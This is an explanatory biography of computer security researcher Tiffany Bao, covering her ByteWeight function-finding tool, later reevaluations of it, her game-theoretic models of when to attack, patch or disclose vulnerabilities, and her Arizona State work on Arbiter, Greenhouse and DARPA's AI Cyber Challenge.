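# Tiffany Bao: career and research in automated software security

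## Doctoral training at Carnegie Mellon and the ByteWeight function finder

Tiffany Bao is a computer security researcher and an associate professor at Arizona State University. She works on tools that find software flaws with little human help, and on what she calls cyber autonomy, in which machines also decide how to respond to the flaws they find. The earliest of her main papers, from her doctoral years at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, addresses the more basic problem of telling where a program's functions begin and end without the source code.

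### Programs without source code

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine code that a processor runs. Software companies mostly ship only the binary, criminals do not publish the source of their malware, and firms lose the source of old systems they still depend on. In these cases, finding out what a program does or where it is flawed requires binary analysis, which means working from the machine code.

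Analyzing binaries is hard mainly because compilation discards information. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 246 papers that apply AI to this work, lists names, types, abstractions and design intent among the information an analyst may never recover. The same source code can also produce very different binaries, depending on the compiler, its settings and the processor.

A few more terms recur throughout Bao's work. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is an input or program that uses it, such as a document that takes over the computer of anyone who opens it. A patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. Security people practise these skills in capture the flag contests (CTFs), where teams solve security tasks for points or, in the attack-and-defence kind, patch their own copies of a set of programs while exploiting other teams' copies.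 A cyber reasoning system is a machine that, without human help, finds and patches vulnerabilities and, in some contests, exploits them.

### Brumley's group and the Cyber Grand Challenge

Bao took her doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon under David Brumley, and was a member of CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. Her Arizona State University staff profile lists a Carnegie Mellon Presidential Fellowship among her honours. Brumley and his co-authors had already built BAP, a general platform for analysing binaries, and he led ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon.

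ForAllSecure's best-known success came in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up to test whether machines could play capture the flag on their own. More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Without human help, their machines looked for flaws in the contest's programs, defended their own copies and attacked those of the other six. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, records 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours. After an audit of the scores, DARPA (2016) confirmed that ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, had come first. The company won $2 million of the nearly $4 million in prizes. Mayhem also became the first machine invited to the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, the hacker convention, where it would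 play against people.

ForAllSecure won the contest without Bao. *Overcoming the Human Bottleneck with Autonomy* (Tkacik, 2018), a university profile, reports that she was back in Pittsburgh at the time, busy with her own research. She later drew on the contest in her dissertation, *Autonomous Computer Security Game* (Bao, 2018), which uses Mayhem and the Shellphish team's rival finalist as its concrete cases. She and her co-authors also replayed Shellphish's match with a different strategy.

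Her first contribution to the field, ByteWeight, came two years before the final. It finds functions in binary code, which any such machine has to do correctly before it can do much else.

### Why functions are hard to find

Source code consists largely of functions, named blocks that each do one job and that other parts of the program can call. Analysts also want to work function by function. *Padding Matters* (Springer, Schmitz and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 30 of 61 methods for comparing binaries operate on whole functions. Some defences depend on functions too. Control-flow integrity, for example, needs a list of the places a program may legitimately jump to so that it can block jumps to anywhere else.

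A compiler can record each function's name and starting address in a table inside the binary. Developers usually strip out that table before release, and the program runs just as well without it because call instructions use addresses rather than names. The stripped code is a long run of bytes in which functions follow one another, sometimes with filler or data in between.

Tools can find some functions by following calls. If an instruction calls address 5000, a function presumably starts there. But programs also compute addresses while they run, and reading the code is not always enough to determine them. So tools have long used signatures as well, which are byte patterns that experts have noticed at the start of functions. On 64-bit Intel processors, a function often begins with `push rbp` followed by `mov rbp, rsp`, two instructions that save the caller's position on the stack and set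 the function's own.

That signature works well on unoptimised code. An optimising compiler often drops the two instructions, so the function begins directly with its main work. The compiler may also insert a small function into a larger one, or split one function into two pieces that are far apart. Each new compiler, and sometimes each new version, generates code differently, so someone has to keep writing new signatures.

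### How ByteWeight learns its signatures

In *BYTEWEIGHT*, Bao, Burket and colleagues (2014) used a program to write the signatures instead. Bao was the first of five authors, with Jonathan Burket, Maverick Woo and Brumley at Carnegie Mellon and Rafael Turner at the University of Chicago. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2014. Nathan Rosenblum and colleagues had already applied learning from examples to function finding in 2008, treating it as a classification problem with a different statistical model.

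The researchers train ByteWeight on binaries they compile from source code, so they know the address of each function. ByteWeight takes the first few bytes of each function or, in the other version of the method, the first few instructions. Before storing instructions, it normalises them by replacing specific numbers and the targets of calls and jumps with general placeholders, so that functions that differ only in an address look the same.

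ByteWeight stores the sequences in a prefix tree. Each step down from the root adds one byte or instruction, so each node represents the sequence on the path leading to it, and sequences that begin the same way share the first part of their path. ByteWeight then goes through the training binaries again and counts how often each node's sequence occurs at a real function start (*s*) and how often it occurs anywhere else (*e*). The node's weight is *s* / (*s* + *e*).

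Suppose a pair of instructions appears 90 times at function starts in the training data and 10 times elsewhere. Its node in the tree gets a weight of 90 / (90 + 10) = 0.9, so a new occurrence has an estimated 90% chance of being a function start. Suppose also that the same pair followed by a particular third instruction appears 3 times at function starts and 9 times elsewhere. The node for this longer sequence gets a weight of 3 / 12 = 0.25, so the presence of the third instruction lowers the estimate from 90% to 25%.

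To analyse a new binary, ByteWeight checks every position. At each one, it follows the tree down as far as the bytes or instructions match, then reports a function start if the weight of the last node it reached exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. In the invented example, it would accept the pair when nothing longer matches and reject it when that third instruction follows. An expert could have written both rules, but only after looking at a lot of code from that compiler.

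The tree identifies only where a function starts. To find where it ends, ByteWeight uses more conventional program analysis. It decodes the instructions from the start and follows every jump, collecting the code that execution can reach inside the function. When a jump depends on a computed address, it uses value-set analysis to estimate the possible values. The lowest and highest addresses it collects give the function's boundaries. Calls in this code also point to other functions, some of which the tree may have missed.

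### The 2014 results and the duplicate functions

The authors built 2,200 binaries for Linux and Windows, using three compilers and four levels of optimisation, and tested ByteWeight on them. It identified function starts with 97.30% precision (the share of reported starts that were real) and 97.44% recall (the share of real starts that it reported). For function boundaries, where the end must also be correct, precision was 92.84% and recall was 92.96%.

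The comparison with existing tools drew more attention to the method than the percentages alone could have. Bao and colleagues tested three tools, including their own group's BAP and IDA, the commercial disassembler most used in the industry. ByteWeight missed 44,621 functions, about a sixth of the 266,672 that IDA missed. It also reported 43,992 functions that did not exist, compared with 459,247 for IDA.

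The problem is that the 2,200 binaries came from only 146 programs, compiled repeatedly with different settings. The 2,064 Linux binaries came from 129 GNU utilities, the small standard programs that list files, copy them and so on, and the 136 Windows binaries came from 17 programs. The researchers tested ByteWeight with ten-fold cross-validation, in which they divided the data into ten groups, trained on nine, tested on the tenth and rotated. This procedure is fair if the tenth group is new to the tool.

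Koo, Park and Kim, in *Revisiting Function Identification with Machine Learning*, found that most of the test functions had already appeared in the training data. They took the 64-bit Linux binaries compiled with gcc and normalised the functions much as ByteWeight does. Of about 146,000 functions, only 17,600 (12.1%) were unique. In one of the ten rounds, 91.4% of the normalised functions in the test group also occurred in the training groups. Much of the repetition comes from a library of 776 functions that many of the utilities share. Some is coincidental. For example, a function that stores a line number in one program and a function that sets an option in another compile to the same seven instructions, apart from the address they write to.

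Koo and colleagues then tested ByteWeight on programs outside its training data, 16 from the standard SPEC2017 benchmark suite and four from common server software. They ran the model Bao's team had published, then a version they had retrained on SPEC2017 for about a week. The F1 scores below, which combine precision and recall into a single figure, are for function starts in the binaries compiled with gcc. Ghidra is a free alternative to IDA from the US National Security Agency.

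| Optimisation level | ByteWeight, published model | ByteWeight, retrained | IDA | Ghidra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (O0) | 94.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| O1 | 51.3 | 69.6 | 90.1 | 98.7 |
| O2 | 33.5 | 67.0 | 84.7 | 98.6 |
| O3 | 33.7 | 64.7 | 84.3 | 98.5 |
| All | 61.7 | 78.0 | 91.8 | 98.8 |

(The retrained model crashed on three binaries, so its column rests on slightly fewer functions.)

These figures seriously weaken the 2014 comparison, although nobody disputes the original measurements, and Koo and colleagues stress that they were correct. A score of 97% on functions that are mostly copies of the training data reflects memory more than skill. IDA had no such advantage because nobody had trained it on those utilities, and on unfamiliar programs IDA came out ahead. It also produced very few false finds, with 3,194 across both compilers in a test set of 796,069 functions. A newer version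 of IDA and a different choice of programs may partly explain its improvement.

The paper's other claim, that the method adapts easily to new compilers because it needs only new training data, holds up somewhat better. A week of retraining, with no expert writing rules, raised the overall score from 61.7 to 78.0. But the retrained model still scored below 70 on optimised code, where hand-written signatures were supposed to fail and learned ones to help. Short opening sequences in optimised code probably do not carry enough information, whatever the training set.

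### What came after

Neural networks outperformed the prefix tree within a year. In *Recognizing Functions in Binaries with Neural Networks*, Shin, Song and Moazzezi used the dataset from Bao's paper, including its duplicates, to train a recurrent network, which reads bytes in order and retains information from earlier ones. The network had half ByteWeight's error rate on six of eight benchmarks, performed about as well on the other two, and analysed binaries hundreds of times faster. When Koo and colleagues trained a reimplementation of the network on SPEC2017 and tested it on the server software, it scored 90.1, well above ByteWeight but below Ghidra.

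Learned tools have kept improving, but there is also more evidence that they sometimes learn the wrong thing. In 2025, Springer and colleagues tested eight function finders on Windows binaries from the Chromium browser and a leaked piece of ransomware, with 1,092,820 known function starts. On 64-bit Chromium, IDA came first with an F1 of 98.44%. DeepDi, a neural tool from 2022, followed at 97% and ran much faster than the rest. The researchers then randomised the padding, the filler bytes that compilers put between functions, which doesn't change how a program behaves. Scores for learned tools fell by 30 to 70 percentage points, apparently because the networks had relied on the padding. DeepDi was the least sensitive of them. ByteWeight was not among the eight tools tested. Its tree looks only forwards from a candidate address, so it could not have used the padding in front of a function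 as a clue, though this may matter little given its other scores.

Researchers still publish new methods for the first steps of binary analysis, such as *Disa* (2025), a disassembler that uses attention, a mechanism central to today's language models. But interest has largely shifted to analyses that begin once the functions are known. *SoK* assigns only six of its 246 papers to finding instruction and function boundaries, compared with 37 to code similarity and 41 to malware detection. The newest systems are agents, language models that run analysis tools themselves. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) reports that they mostly read the output of Ghidra or IDA, which translate machine code back into something resembling C. These older tools locate the functions before the model reads the code.

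## When to attack, patch or wait: the game theory of 2017 and 2018

By the time Bao finished her doctorate in 2018, the Cyber Grand Challenge had shown that machines could find and patch software flaws. "We don't have automatic strategy yet," she told Tkacik. Someone who finds a flaw still has to decide whether to patch it privately or report it to the vendor. Reporting can backfire because attackers can get clues about the flaw from the vendor's patch before everyone has installed it. Bao expected the number of flaws to grow with the amount of code until people could no longer keep up with these decisions, a problem she called the human bottleneck.

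Governments face a harder version of the choice. An intelligence agency that finds a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, can either report it or use it against somebody. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has stated that it discloses 91% of the zero-days it finds, after its analysts weigh the risks by hand. In *How Shall We Play a Game?*, presented at the IEEE Computer Security Foundations Symposium in 2017, Bao and five co-authors tried to compute the decision instead. Bao, the first author, and Brumley were at Carnegie Mellon. The other four were at the University of California, Santa Barbara, among them Yan Shoshitaishvili and Ruoyu Wang, who later became Bao's colleagues at Arizona State.

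### Two earlier models

*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models two rival states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw chooses once whether to attack or defend. Defending means telling the vendor, who immediately fixes the flaw for both states, and has a payoff of 0. The first state to attack gains 1 and the other loses 1.

Let *p* be the chance that state 1 finds the flaw first. The model also uses *p* for the chance that state 2 then fails to find it independently. If state 2 always defends, state 1 earns 0 by defending and *p* × *p* by attacking, so attacking is better whenever *p* is above zero. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defence is therefore never an equilibrium, and at least one state always plans to attack.

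In *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (2012), Schramm, Alderson and colleagues studied when to attack. In their model, a weapon becomes more damaging the longer its owner develops it, but loses its value if the opponent finds the same flaw. They concluded that a player usually loses more than it gains by waiting. They assumed that players always know whether the opponent has found the flaw.

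Bao and colleagues objected that states keep their zero-days secret, so nobody has that knowledge. They also objected that both models end the game after one action, which rules out plans such as patching first and attacking later. The NSA's 91% figure is consistent with such plans, since the agency did not say whether it had exploited any of those flaws before or after disclosing them.

### Actions that leak information

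The 2017 model has two players running the same vulnerable software over many rounds. Only a player that knows about the flaw can act, by attacking, patching or stockpiling, which means keeping the flaw for later. Patching also discloses the flaw, because the authors assume that nobody can distribute a patch in secret. After disclosure, a player with an exploit either attacks or does nothing.

The model is distinctive in that attacking and patching can both help the opponent. A player that detects an attack may be able to copy the exploit and send it back, a move called a ricochet. A player that receives a patch can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the flaw and build an exploit for machines that do not yet have the patch. Brumley and others had shown in 2008 that software can sometimes do this automatically.

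Brumley explains the effect of ricochets with a simpler game in ForAllSecure's *Game Theory*. Blue has 10 vulnerable computers and Red has three, and each captured computer is worth a point. Red can win 10 points and lose only three, so Red attacks. Blue would also attack if Red could never copy its exploit. If Red always could, Blue would risk 10 computers to win three, so it should hold back.

Five numbers describe each player's skill in the full model. The table gives them for the two main examples in the paper.

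| Skill | Case I, player 1 | Case I, player 2 | Case II, player 1 | Case II, player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the flaw in a round (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Chance of reusing an attack it has received (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Machines still open one round after disclosure (from *h*) | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Rounds needed to derive an exploit from a patch (*δ*) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
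| Gain per round from attacking (*u*) | 1 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

The row on open machines relies on a correction to the paper's definition of *h*. Bao and colleagues define it as the share of machines a player has patched, but their formulas multiply an attacker's gain by the victim's *h*, and in their examples *h* starts at 1 and falls. Both make sense only if *h* is the share still unpatched.

### Beliefs about the opponent

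Player 1 cannot see whether player 2 has found the flaw, so it has to estimate. Its best move also depends on what player 2 believes about player 1, on what player 2 thinks player 1 believes, and so on indefinitely. No general method solves games of this kind, even with two players. Bao and her co-authors avoid this problem by assuming that each player knows both players' skill numbers. Each can then calculate what the other must believe.

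This lets them write the beliefs into the description of the game. A state consists of the current round, the round in which someone released a patch (if anyone has), and two probabilities. One of these, *b*₂, is the probability player 1 assigns to player 2 having the exploit, and *b*₁ is the reverse. If nobody attacks or patches, *b*₂ changes from one round to the next as follows:

new *b*₂ = 1 − (1 − *b*₂)(1 − *p*₂)

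With the numbers from Case I, a belief of 0.5 rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If player 1 attacks, player 2 may also capture the exploit, which adds a factor of (1 − *q*₂). The belief then rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.975, so after a single attack player 1 is almost certain that player 2 can retaliate.

The authors treat the game as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Player 1 therefore wants the value of a state to be as high as possible and player 2 wants it as low as possible. With *R* for player 1's reward in the current round and *P* for the probability of moving to the next state *s*′, the value of a state *s* is:

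*V*(*s*) = max over *a*₁ of min over *a*₂ of [ *R*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) × *V*(*s*′) ]

For each action *a*₁, player 1 assumes that player 2 will give the most damaging reply *a*₂, then adds this round's reward to the expected value of the next state. It picks the action with the highest total. An action is a plan for both possibilities, such as "attack if I have the exploit, otherwise do nothing". To stop the recursion, the calculation sets the value to zero after a chosen final round. On a poster about the model, Bao and colleagues reported solving a 50-round game in 10 seconds.

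The published algorithm computes the max-min value but does not check whether taking the minimum and maximum in the opposite order gives the same number. This is a technical gap because the players move simultaneously, so the max-min value is only what player 1 can guarantee, and it is an equilibrium value only if the two numbers match. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, they differ unless players randomise.

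Disclosure makes the game much simpler because it leaves only the discloser with a real decision to make. Bao and colleagues prove that once one player has disclosed a flaw, the other should attack as soon as it has an exploit and keep attacking. An attack normally risks revealing the flaw to the victim, but here the victim is the one who disclosed it. The attacker therefore loses nothing by attacking, and gains points unless the victim has finished patching.

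### Disclosing before an attack, and not attacking at all

In Case I, player 1 does best by disclosing the flaw and attacking two rounds later. If both players attacked before disclosure, player 1 would gain 1 and lose 20 in every round. After disclosure, both players start patching, but player 1 patches much faster. By round 2, player 1 has patched all its machines, while 80% of player 2's are still vulnerable. Player 2 may well capture the exploit when player 1 attacks, but can't use it against patched machines. If player 1 attacked earlier, player 2 would have a 90% chance of getting the exploit while some of player 1's machines were still vulnerable.

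Bao and her co-authors also tested shorter versions of the game. In a one-round game, player 1 patches and player 2 attacks. With two rounds, player 1 discloses and then attacks in the next round, and with three or more it waits until the third round to attack. They infer that short games make players more aggressive, which would help explain why a model with only one move favours attack.

Case II is their counterexample to the claim that someone must attack. Player 1 finds flaws easily but has far more to lose from a ricochet than it could gain from attacking. Stockpiling is also risky because player 2 might find the flaw and attack first. So player 1 patches at once and finishes long before player 2 can derive an exploit from the patch. The authors say player 2 would also patch if it found the flaw.

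They then changed one skill at a time. When neither player could reuse an attack, both attacked until the end of the game, since attacking brought a gain and gave the opponent nothing to reuse. When they instead slowed player 2's patching, player 1 attacked, because some of player 2's machines were still vulnerable after player 1 had secured its own. Peace in this model requires both the ability to reuse an attack and fast patching.

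That conclusion is plausible, but the published numbers do not support it well. In Case II, as in Case I, player 1 patches far faster than player 2, so the reasoning from Case I suggests that player 1 should disclose, finish patching and then attack. The peaceful result presumably came from patching speeds that were closer together. The parameter table omits some values and gives some impossible ones for the share of open machines, so readers cannot reproduce either equilibrium from it. The paper also does not explain why player 2 would give up a gain of 20 a round after finding the flaw first.

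Two of the model's simplifications matter more than the others. First, players base their beliefs on public skill numbers, yet a player could fake weakness by never attacking. The authors leave deception to later work. Second, players don't learn from the absence of attacks. Suppose player 2 would always attack once it had an exploit, and player 1 would always notice. If no attack comes, player 1 should conclude that player 2 has no exploit, but in the model it increasingly suspects that player 2 has one. The authors acknowledge this problem too.

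They also cover one vulnerability at a time and include no reward for disclosure, such as a better reputation. In *Disclose or Exploit?* (2020), Chen, Han and colleagues model a series of vulnerabilities and give a positive payoff to whoever discloses first. But they assume that exploitation stops at disclosure, so the strategy from Case I cannot occur in their game.

### Replaying Shellphish's match

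Bao and colleagues tested the approach on the Cyber Grand Challenge final, where Shellphish had come third. Shellphish had attacked and patched as soon as it could, so its record gave a fair idea of its technical skill, separate from strategy. DARPA had published each team's score for each program and round. The researchers treated Shellphish as one player and the other six teams as a single opponent.

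In a first experiment, they estimated the skill numbers from the first 80 rounds, then recalculated the remaining rounds for the 11 programs in play. Shellphish's score rose from 38,598.7 to 40,733.3. The team improved on five programs and did no worse on the other six.

For the whole match, the researchers estimated the numbers from only the first 15 rounds. Shellphish's total rose about 5.5%, from 254,452 to 268,543 points. That would have moved it from third place to second, ahead of a team with 262,036, and increased its prize by $250,000. It would still have finished about 1,500 points behind the winner, which had 270,042.

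This is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. The opponents' moves were kept as they were in 2016, but real teams might have responded if Shellphish had played differently. The contest was also not zero-sum, so the authors replaced the reward function and calculated the equilibrium for the current round only, without the look-ahead that distinguishes their model from earlier ones.

The only change in behaviour they describe is that the new strategy withdrew some patches. A patch can slow down or break a program, which lost teams points in the contest, and after one round Shellphish would have known how many. It could then compare that loss with the losses it expected from attacks. This is a sensible comparison that a machine can make quickly, but the two-player model includes no penalty for patching. The replay supports the general idea that choosing when to patch gains points, but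 it provides little evidence about ricochets or attacking after disclosure.

### Reusing a captured exploit

How easily a player can reuse an attack matters a great deal in the model, and Bao also studied whether a machine could do it. She was first author of *Your Exploit is Mine*, a paper written with Wang, Shoshitaishvili and Brumley for the 2017 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. People already reused attacks by hand in hacking contests. The paper quotes the team Shellphish as saying that most of its points at a recent DEF CON had probably come from stolen exploits.

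An exploit usually ends with a payload, the attacker's code that does what the attacker wants on the machine. Someone who captures an exploit will normally want a different payload, but simply swapping the bytes often breaks the exploit. Bao and her colleagues built ShellSwap to make the change automatically. They suggest that defenders could also use it to study a captured attack safely by replacing its payload with a harmless one.

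Bao and her coauthors tested ShellSwap on 20 exploits for 11 vulnerable programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge. They tried five replacement payloads with each exploit, for a total of 100 cases. ShellSwap produced a working exploit in 88 of them, while an earlier method, which they reimplemented for comparison, succeeded in 31.

ShellSwap took about 20 seconds on average for 57 of its successes, but more than two and a half hours on average for the other 31. The game model assumes that players return an attack in the next round, but rounds in the 2016 final lasted around six minutes, so a typical slow case would have arrived some 25 rounds late. The system also handles only exploits that take control of a program and work the same way every time. The contest programs were simpler targets than most commercial software, so the 88% success rate is probably optimistic for attacks outside a contest.

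The authors accept that attackers could also use such a system, but argue that the same is true of almost all security research. They hope that demonstrating the danger will lead to better defences.

### The dissertation and the NSA award

Bao combined the two kinds of work in her August 2018 dissertation. She treated attackers and defenders as algorithms playing a game against each other, looked for their best strategies, and then investigated the techniques real systems would need to carry out the moves.

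In one of its experiments, Bao estimated how Shellphish would have done in the Cyber Grand Challenge without ByteWeight, her own earlier tool, which the team had used. ForAllSecure reports that the team would still have come third. Brumley concluded that IDA had been good enough at finding functions and that the money would have been better spent on fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see what makes it fail. The result is rather disappointing for ByteWeight and a good argument for doing this kind of analysis before building a tool. Bao said more generally in ASU News' *Changing the game* that a security technique has practical merit only as far as it helps to achieve a security goal.

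She was speaking about the NSA's sixth annual prize for the best scientific cybersecurity paper, which the game-theory paper had won. The NSA chose it from 28 nominations for work published in 2017 and held the ceremony on 30 November 2018. The expert reviewers, who included the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, praised the effort to validate the strategy on Shellphish's match and the paper's realistic assumptions, which they found refreshing in game theory. According to the biography in SoS-VO's *How Shall We Play a Game?*, Bao also won an award at USENIX HotSec for a talk that combined binary analysis with game theory.

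Sean Peisert, who chaired the IEEE Computer Society's technical committee on security and privacy, predicted that the work would have a lasting impact on the field and said that cybersecurity had historically made too little effective use of game theory (IEEE Computer Society, *IEEE 30th Computer Security Foundations Symposium (CFS) Paper Wins NSA Best Scientific*, 2018). Collins, Xu and Brown wrote in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) that, to their knowledge, practitioners still hardly used it.

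## Arizona State, Shellphish and the AI Cyber Challenge, 2018 to 2025

Bao joined Arizona State University in autumn 2018, alongside Yan Shoshitaishvili and Ruoyu "Fish" Wang, who had worked with her on both 2017 papers. Her earlier main papers had four to six authors, with Bao first. The 2023 papers that the university lists for her have seven to fourteen authors, usually with a doctoral student first, so her own contribution is harder to identify.

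### The SEFCOM laboratory

Much of this work comes from SEFCOM, the Laboratory of Security Engineering for Future Computing. Its founding director, Gail-Joon Ahn, works on access control, identity, privacy and formal models of security, according to Arizona State University's *Gail-Joon Ahn*. Bao co-directs the lab with Ahn, Shoshitaishvili, Adam Doupé and Wang, according to Wang's homepage, *Ruoyu (Fish) Wang*. She is also associate director of research acceleration at the university's Center for Cybersecurity and Trusted Foundations, which Doupé directs.

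Wang specialises in binary analysis and reverse engineering. He and Shoshitaishvili co-founded angr, an open-source platform for binary analysis. Shoshitaishvili works on finding vulnerabilities automatically and started pwn.college, a website that teaches students practical security. Doupé's interests include web security, mobile security and online crime. He told The State Press about fake shops that take an order and send either nothing or a knock-off (*How ASU's SEFCOM is changing the world of cybersecurity*, 2025). Bao co-wrote a 2023 paper on detecting such shops with nine others. She has also taught the university's courses on software security and computer systems security.

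### Running the DEF CON contest

Several of the same people belonged to the Order of the Overflow, which ran the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest from 2018 to 2021. In *The Order of the Overflow*, their bid to run the contest, Shoshitaishvili, Crowell and Doupé did not include Bao on the proposed team. A later member list in the group's *OOO Philosophy* describes her as a "PPP hacker and current ASU professor", referring to Carnegie Mellon's hacking team. Her SoS-VO biography says she had hosted the contest since 2018, but neither source describes her duties.

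The organisers had a conflict of interest because many of them belonged to Shellphish, a hacking team that began at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and intended to keep competing. The organisers promised to store contest data on machines Shellphish could not reach, to give no team private information, and not to play with Shellphish in any event that affected the standings. Shellphish's members in Santa Barbara would keep playing and take no part in the hosting.

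### Adding people to the machine

Bao had described human decisions as the bottleneck in security, but her new colleagues were looking for ways to put people back into automated systems. In 2019, DARPA gave a group of universities $11.7 million for a project called CHECRS, under its programme on humans and computers searching for flaws together. Arizona State received $6.6 million of this, and Wang led the university's team.

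In Arizona State University's *ASU researchers add human ingenuity to automated security tool*, Wang argued that human analysts still found most vulnerabilities because their knowledge and intuition counted for more than a computer's speed. Under the plan, the machine would run the search, hand any task it got stuck on to a person, and move on to something else while the person worked on it. People without security expertise, such as software developers or testers, could help. The machine would also learn from their answers so that it could eventually do more of these tasks itself.

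Shoshitaishvili led the work on involving people, and Wang led the work on making machines understand programs more as people do. The university listed Bao as the team's expert on game theory and on how cyber reasoning systems plan their actions. DARPA intended to test the result in week-long contests against professional analysts. The announcement describes only plans and does not show whether the combination of people and machines worked.

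### Arbiter: a broad search and a narrow check

Tools look for flaws in two broad ways. Static analysis examines code without running it. It covers a whole program quickly but produces many false alarms. Dynamic analysis runs the code, or simulates running it, and is more reliable on the code it reaches, but that is only a small part of a large program. *Arbiter* (Vadayath, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) used a static search to find suspicious code and a dynamic technique to discard the false alarms.

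The dynamic part is symbolic execution, which replaces a program's concrete inputs with symbols and works out which values lead down which path. A large program has far too many paths to follow from the start, so Arbiter executes only the short stretch of code that the static search picked out and treats whatever the program did earlier as unknown.

One flaw it looks for is a miscalculation of how much memory to request. Many programs request memory through their own function, which adds a few bytes for bookkeeping and passes the request on. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers wrap round to zero at 4,294,967,296. If the program requests 4,294,967,290 bytes and the function adds 16, the total is 10. The program gets a 10-byte block and writes far more than that into it, which may let an attacker take control.

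Arbiter finds such cases by locating the calls that request memory and tracing the size back to where it entered the function. It then checks symbolically whether any input could make one of the numbers in the sum larger than the total. That can't normally happen when adding positive numbers, so any such input must have made the total wrap round. In the example, 4,294,967,290 is larger than the total of 10. The researchers found that some functions reduce the requested size on purpose, which causes false alarms.

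The method works only for flaws that an analyst can describe as data flowing between two points, at least one of which is easy to find in the binary, such as a call to a standard function. The data must also not pass through pointers that are hard to resolve. Describing a new kind of flaw takes about 75 lines of code. Vadayath and colleagues described four kinds and ran Arbiter on 76,516 programs from Ubuntu Linux.

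| Flaw | Alerts | Programs with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation of memory size | 436 | 366 |
| Failure to check whether an operation succeeded | 159 | 126 |
| Text template that an attacker may control | 158 | 119 |
| Predictable starting value for random numbers | 377 | 370 |

That is 1,130 alerts in all, few enough to check by hand. Not all of them were real flaws, but the search found an exploitable vulnerability in the software that runs Perl programs and a memory error that the OCaml compiler put into every 32-bit program it produced. The OCaml error is a particularly good argument for binary analysis, since nobody could have found it by reading the programs' source code.

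Bao was the ninth of the 12 authors, who came from Arizona State, the French research institute EURECOM, the University of Southern California (USC) and Cisco. Jayakrishna Vadayath of Arizona State was the first author. Christophe Hauser, one of the USC authors, told Cohen in *Finding Bugs Faster Than Hackers* that the models behind the method sometimes reach theoretical limits, and that machine learning might help extend those limits.

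### Greenhouse: running a router's software without the router

Fuzzing requires running the program, which is difficult with firmware, the software built into devices such as home routers. Buying thousands of devices is impractical, so researchers try to run the firmware on ordinary computers, which they call rehosting. But firmware depends on hardware that an ordinary computer doesn't have. A router, for example, often keeps its settings in a special kind of memory, and its firmware may fail without that memory.

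Earlier tools tried to imitate the whole device. One of the best known, FirmAE, had a reported success rate of 79%. *Greenhouse* (Tay, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that almost half of those successes did not work well enough to test. FirmAE counted a web server as running if it gave any response, even an error page.

Tay and colleagues questioned whether researchers needed to imitate the whole device. They found that only 14% of a random sample of 100 published firmware vulnerabilities involved hardware. Greenhouse therefore runs a single service, such as the web server an owner uses to change a router's settings, and any processes that service starts.

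Greenhouse works in a loop. One component starts the service, another checks whether it behaves properly, and a third tries to remove whatever stopped it. The fix may be a simple substitute for something missing, or a change to the binary that skips a hardware check. Greenhouse then reruns the service and applies further fixes only if needed. Once the service works, Greenhouse packages it so that other researchers can run it on their own machines.

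The researchers collected 7,140 firmware images from nine manufacturers, and Greenhouse got the web server fully working in 2,841 of them, or 39.7%. This is much lower than FirmAE's 79%, but the standard was stricter. In their own comparison, Greenhouse did slightly better than the earlier tools and mostly succeeded on firmware that those tools did not. Combining the approaches brought the number of working images to 3,981.

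They then attacked the rehosted services with known exploits and confirmed 717 publicly known vulnerabilities. Fuzzing 2,612 of the services produced 11,395 distinct crashes. The team examined 79 of these, from 14 services, and confirmed 26 zero-days. That rate can't be applied to the remaining crashes, because one flaw can cause many crashes and an imperfect imitation of a device can cause crashes that wouldn't occur on the real one.

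All 14 authors were at Arizona State. Hui Jun Tay was listed first and Bao twelfth, among the four faculty members at the end. Supervisors are often listed there, so her position doesn't show how much of the design was hers. On *RetSpill*, a 2023 paper about attacking the core of Linux, she was last of eight authors, where the senior researcher is usually listed, which suggests she had a larger role.

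Later work has challenged isolating a single service. *HouseFuzz* (2025) argues that existing methods test too little of firmware services because they oversimplify them, when a service often consists of several processes working together. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *User-Space Dependency-Aware Rehosting for Linux-Based Firmware Binaries*, kept the lightweight emulation but accounted more fully for a service's dependencies.

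### The AI Cyber Challenge

Shellphish, whose 2016 match Bao had replayed, entered another DARPA contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, to test whether language models could help machines find and patch flaws in open-source software. Two differences from the 2016 contest matter for Bao's earlier work. The machines had the source code, so they did not need to recover functions from binaries, and they did not attack one another.

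*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), by Zhang, Park and colleagues, including organisers and members of rival teams, is the most detailed study of the contest. In the final, each system ran for about 143 hours without human help, with $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. Each system received 53 projects in C and Java, some of which required searching the whole codebase and others checking a recent change. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, modelling them on real ones from the past.

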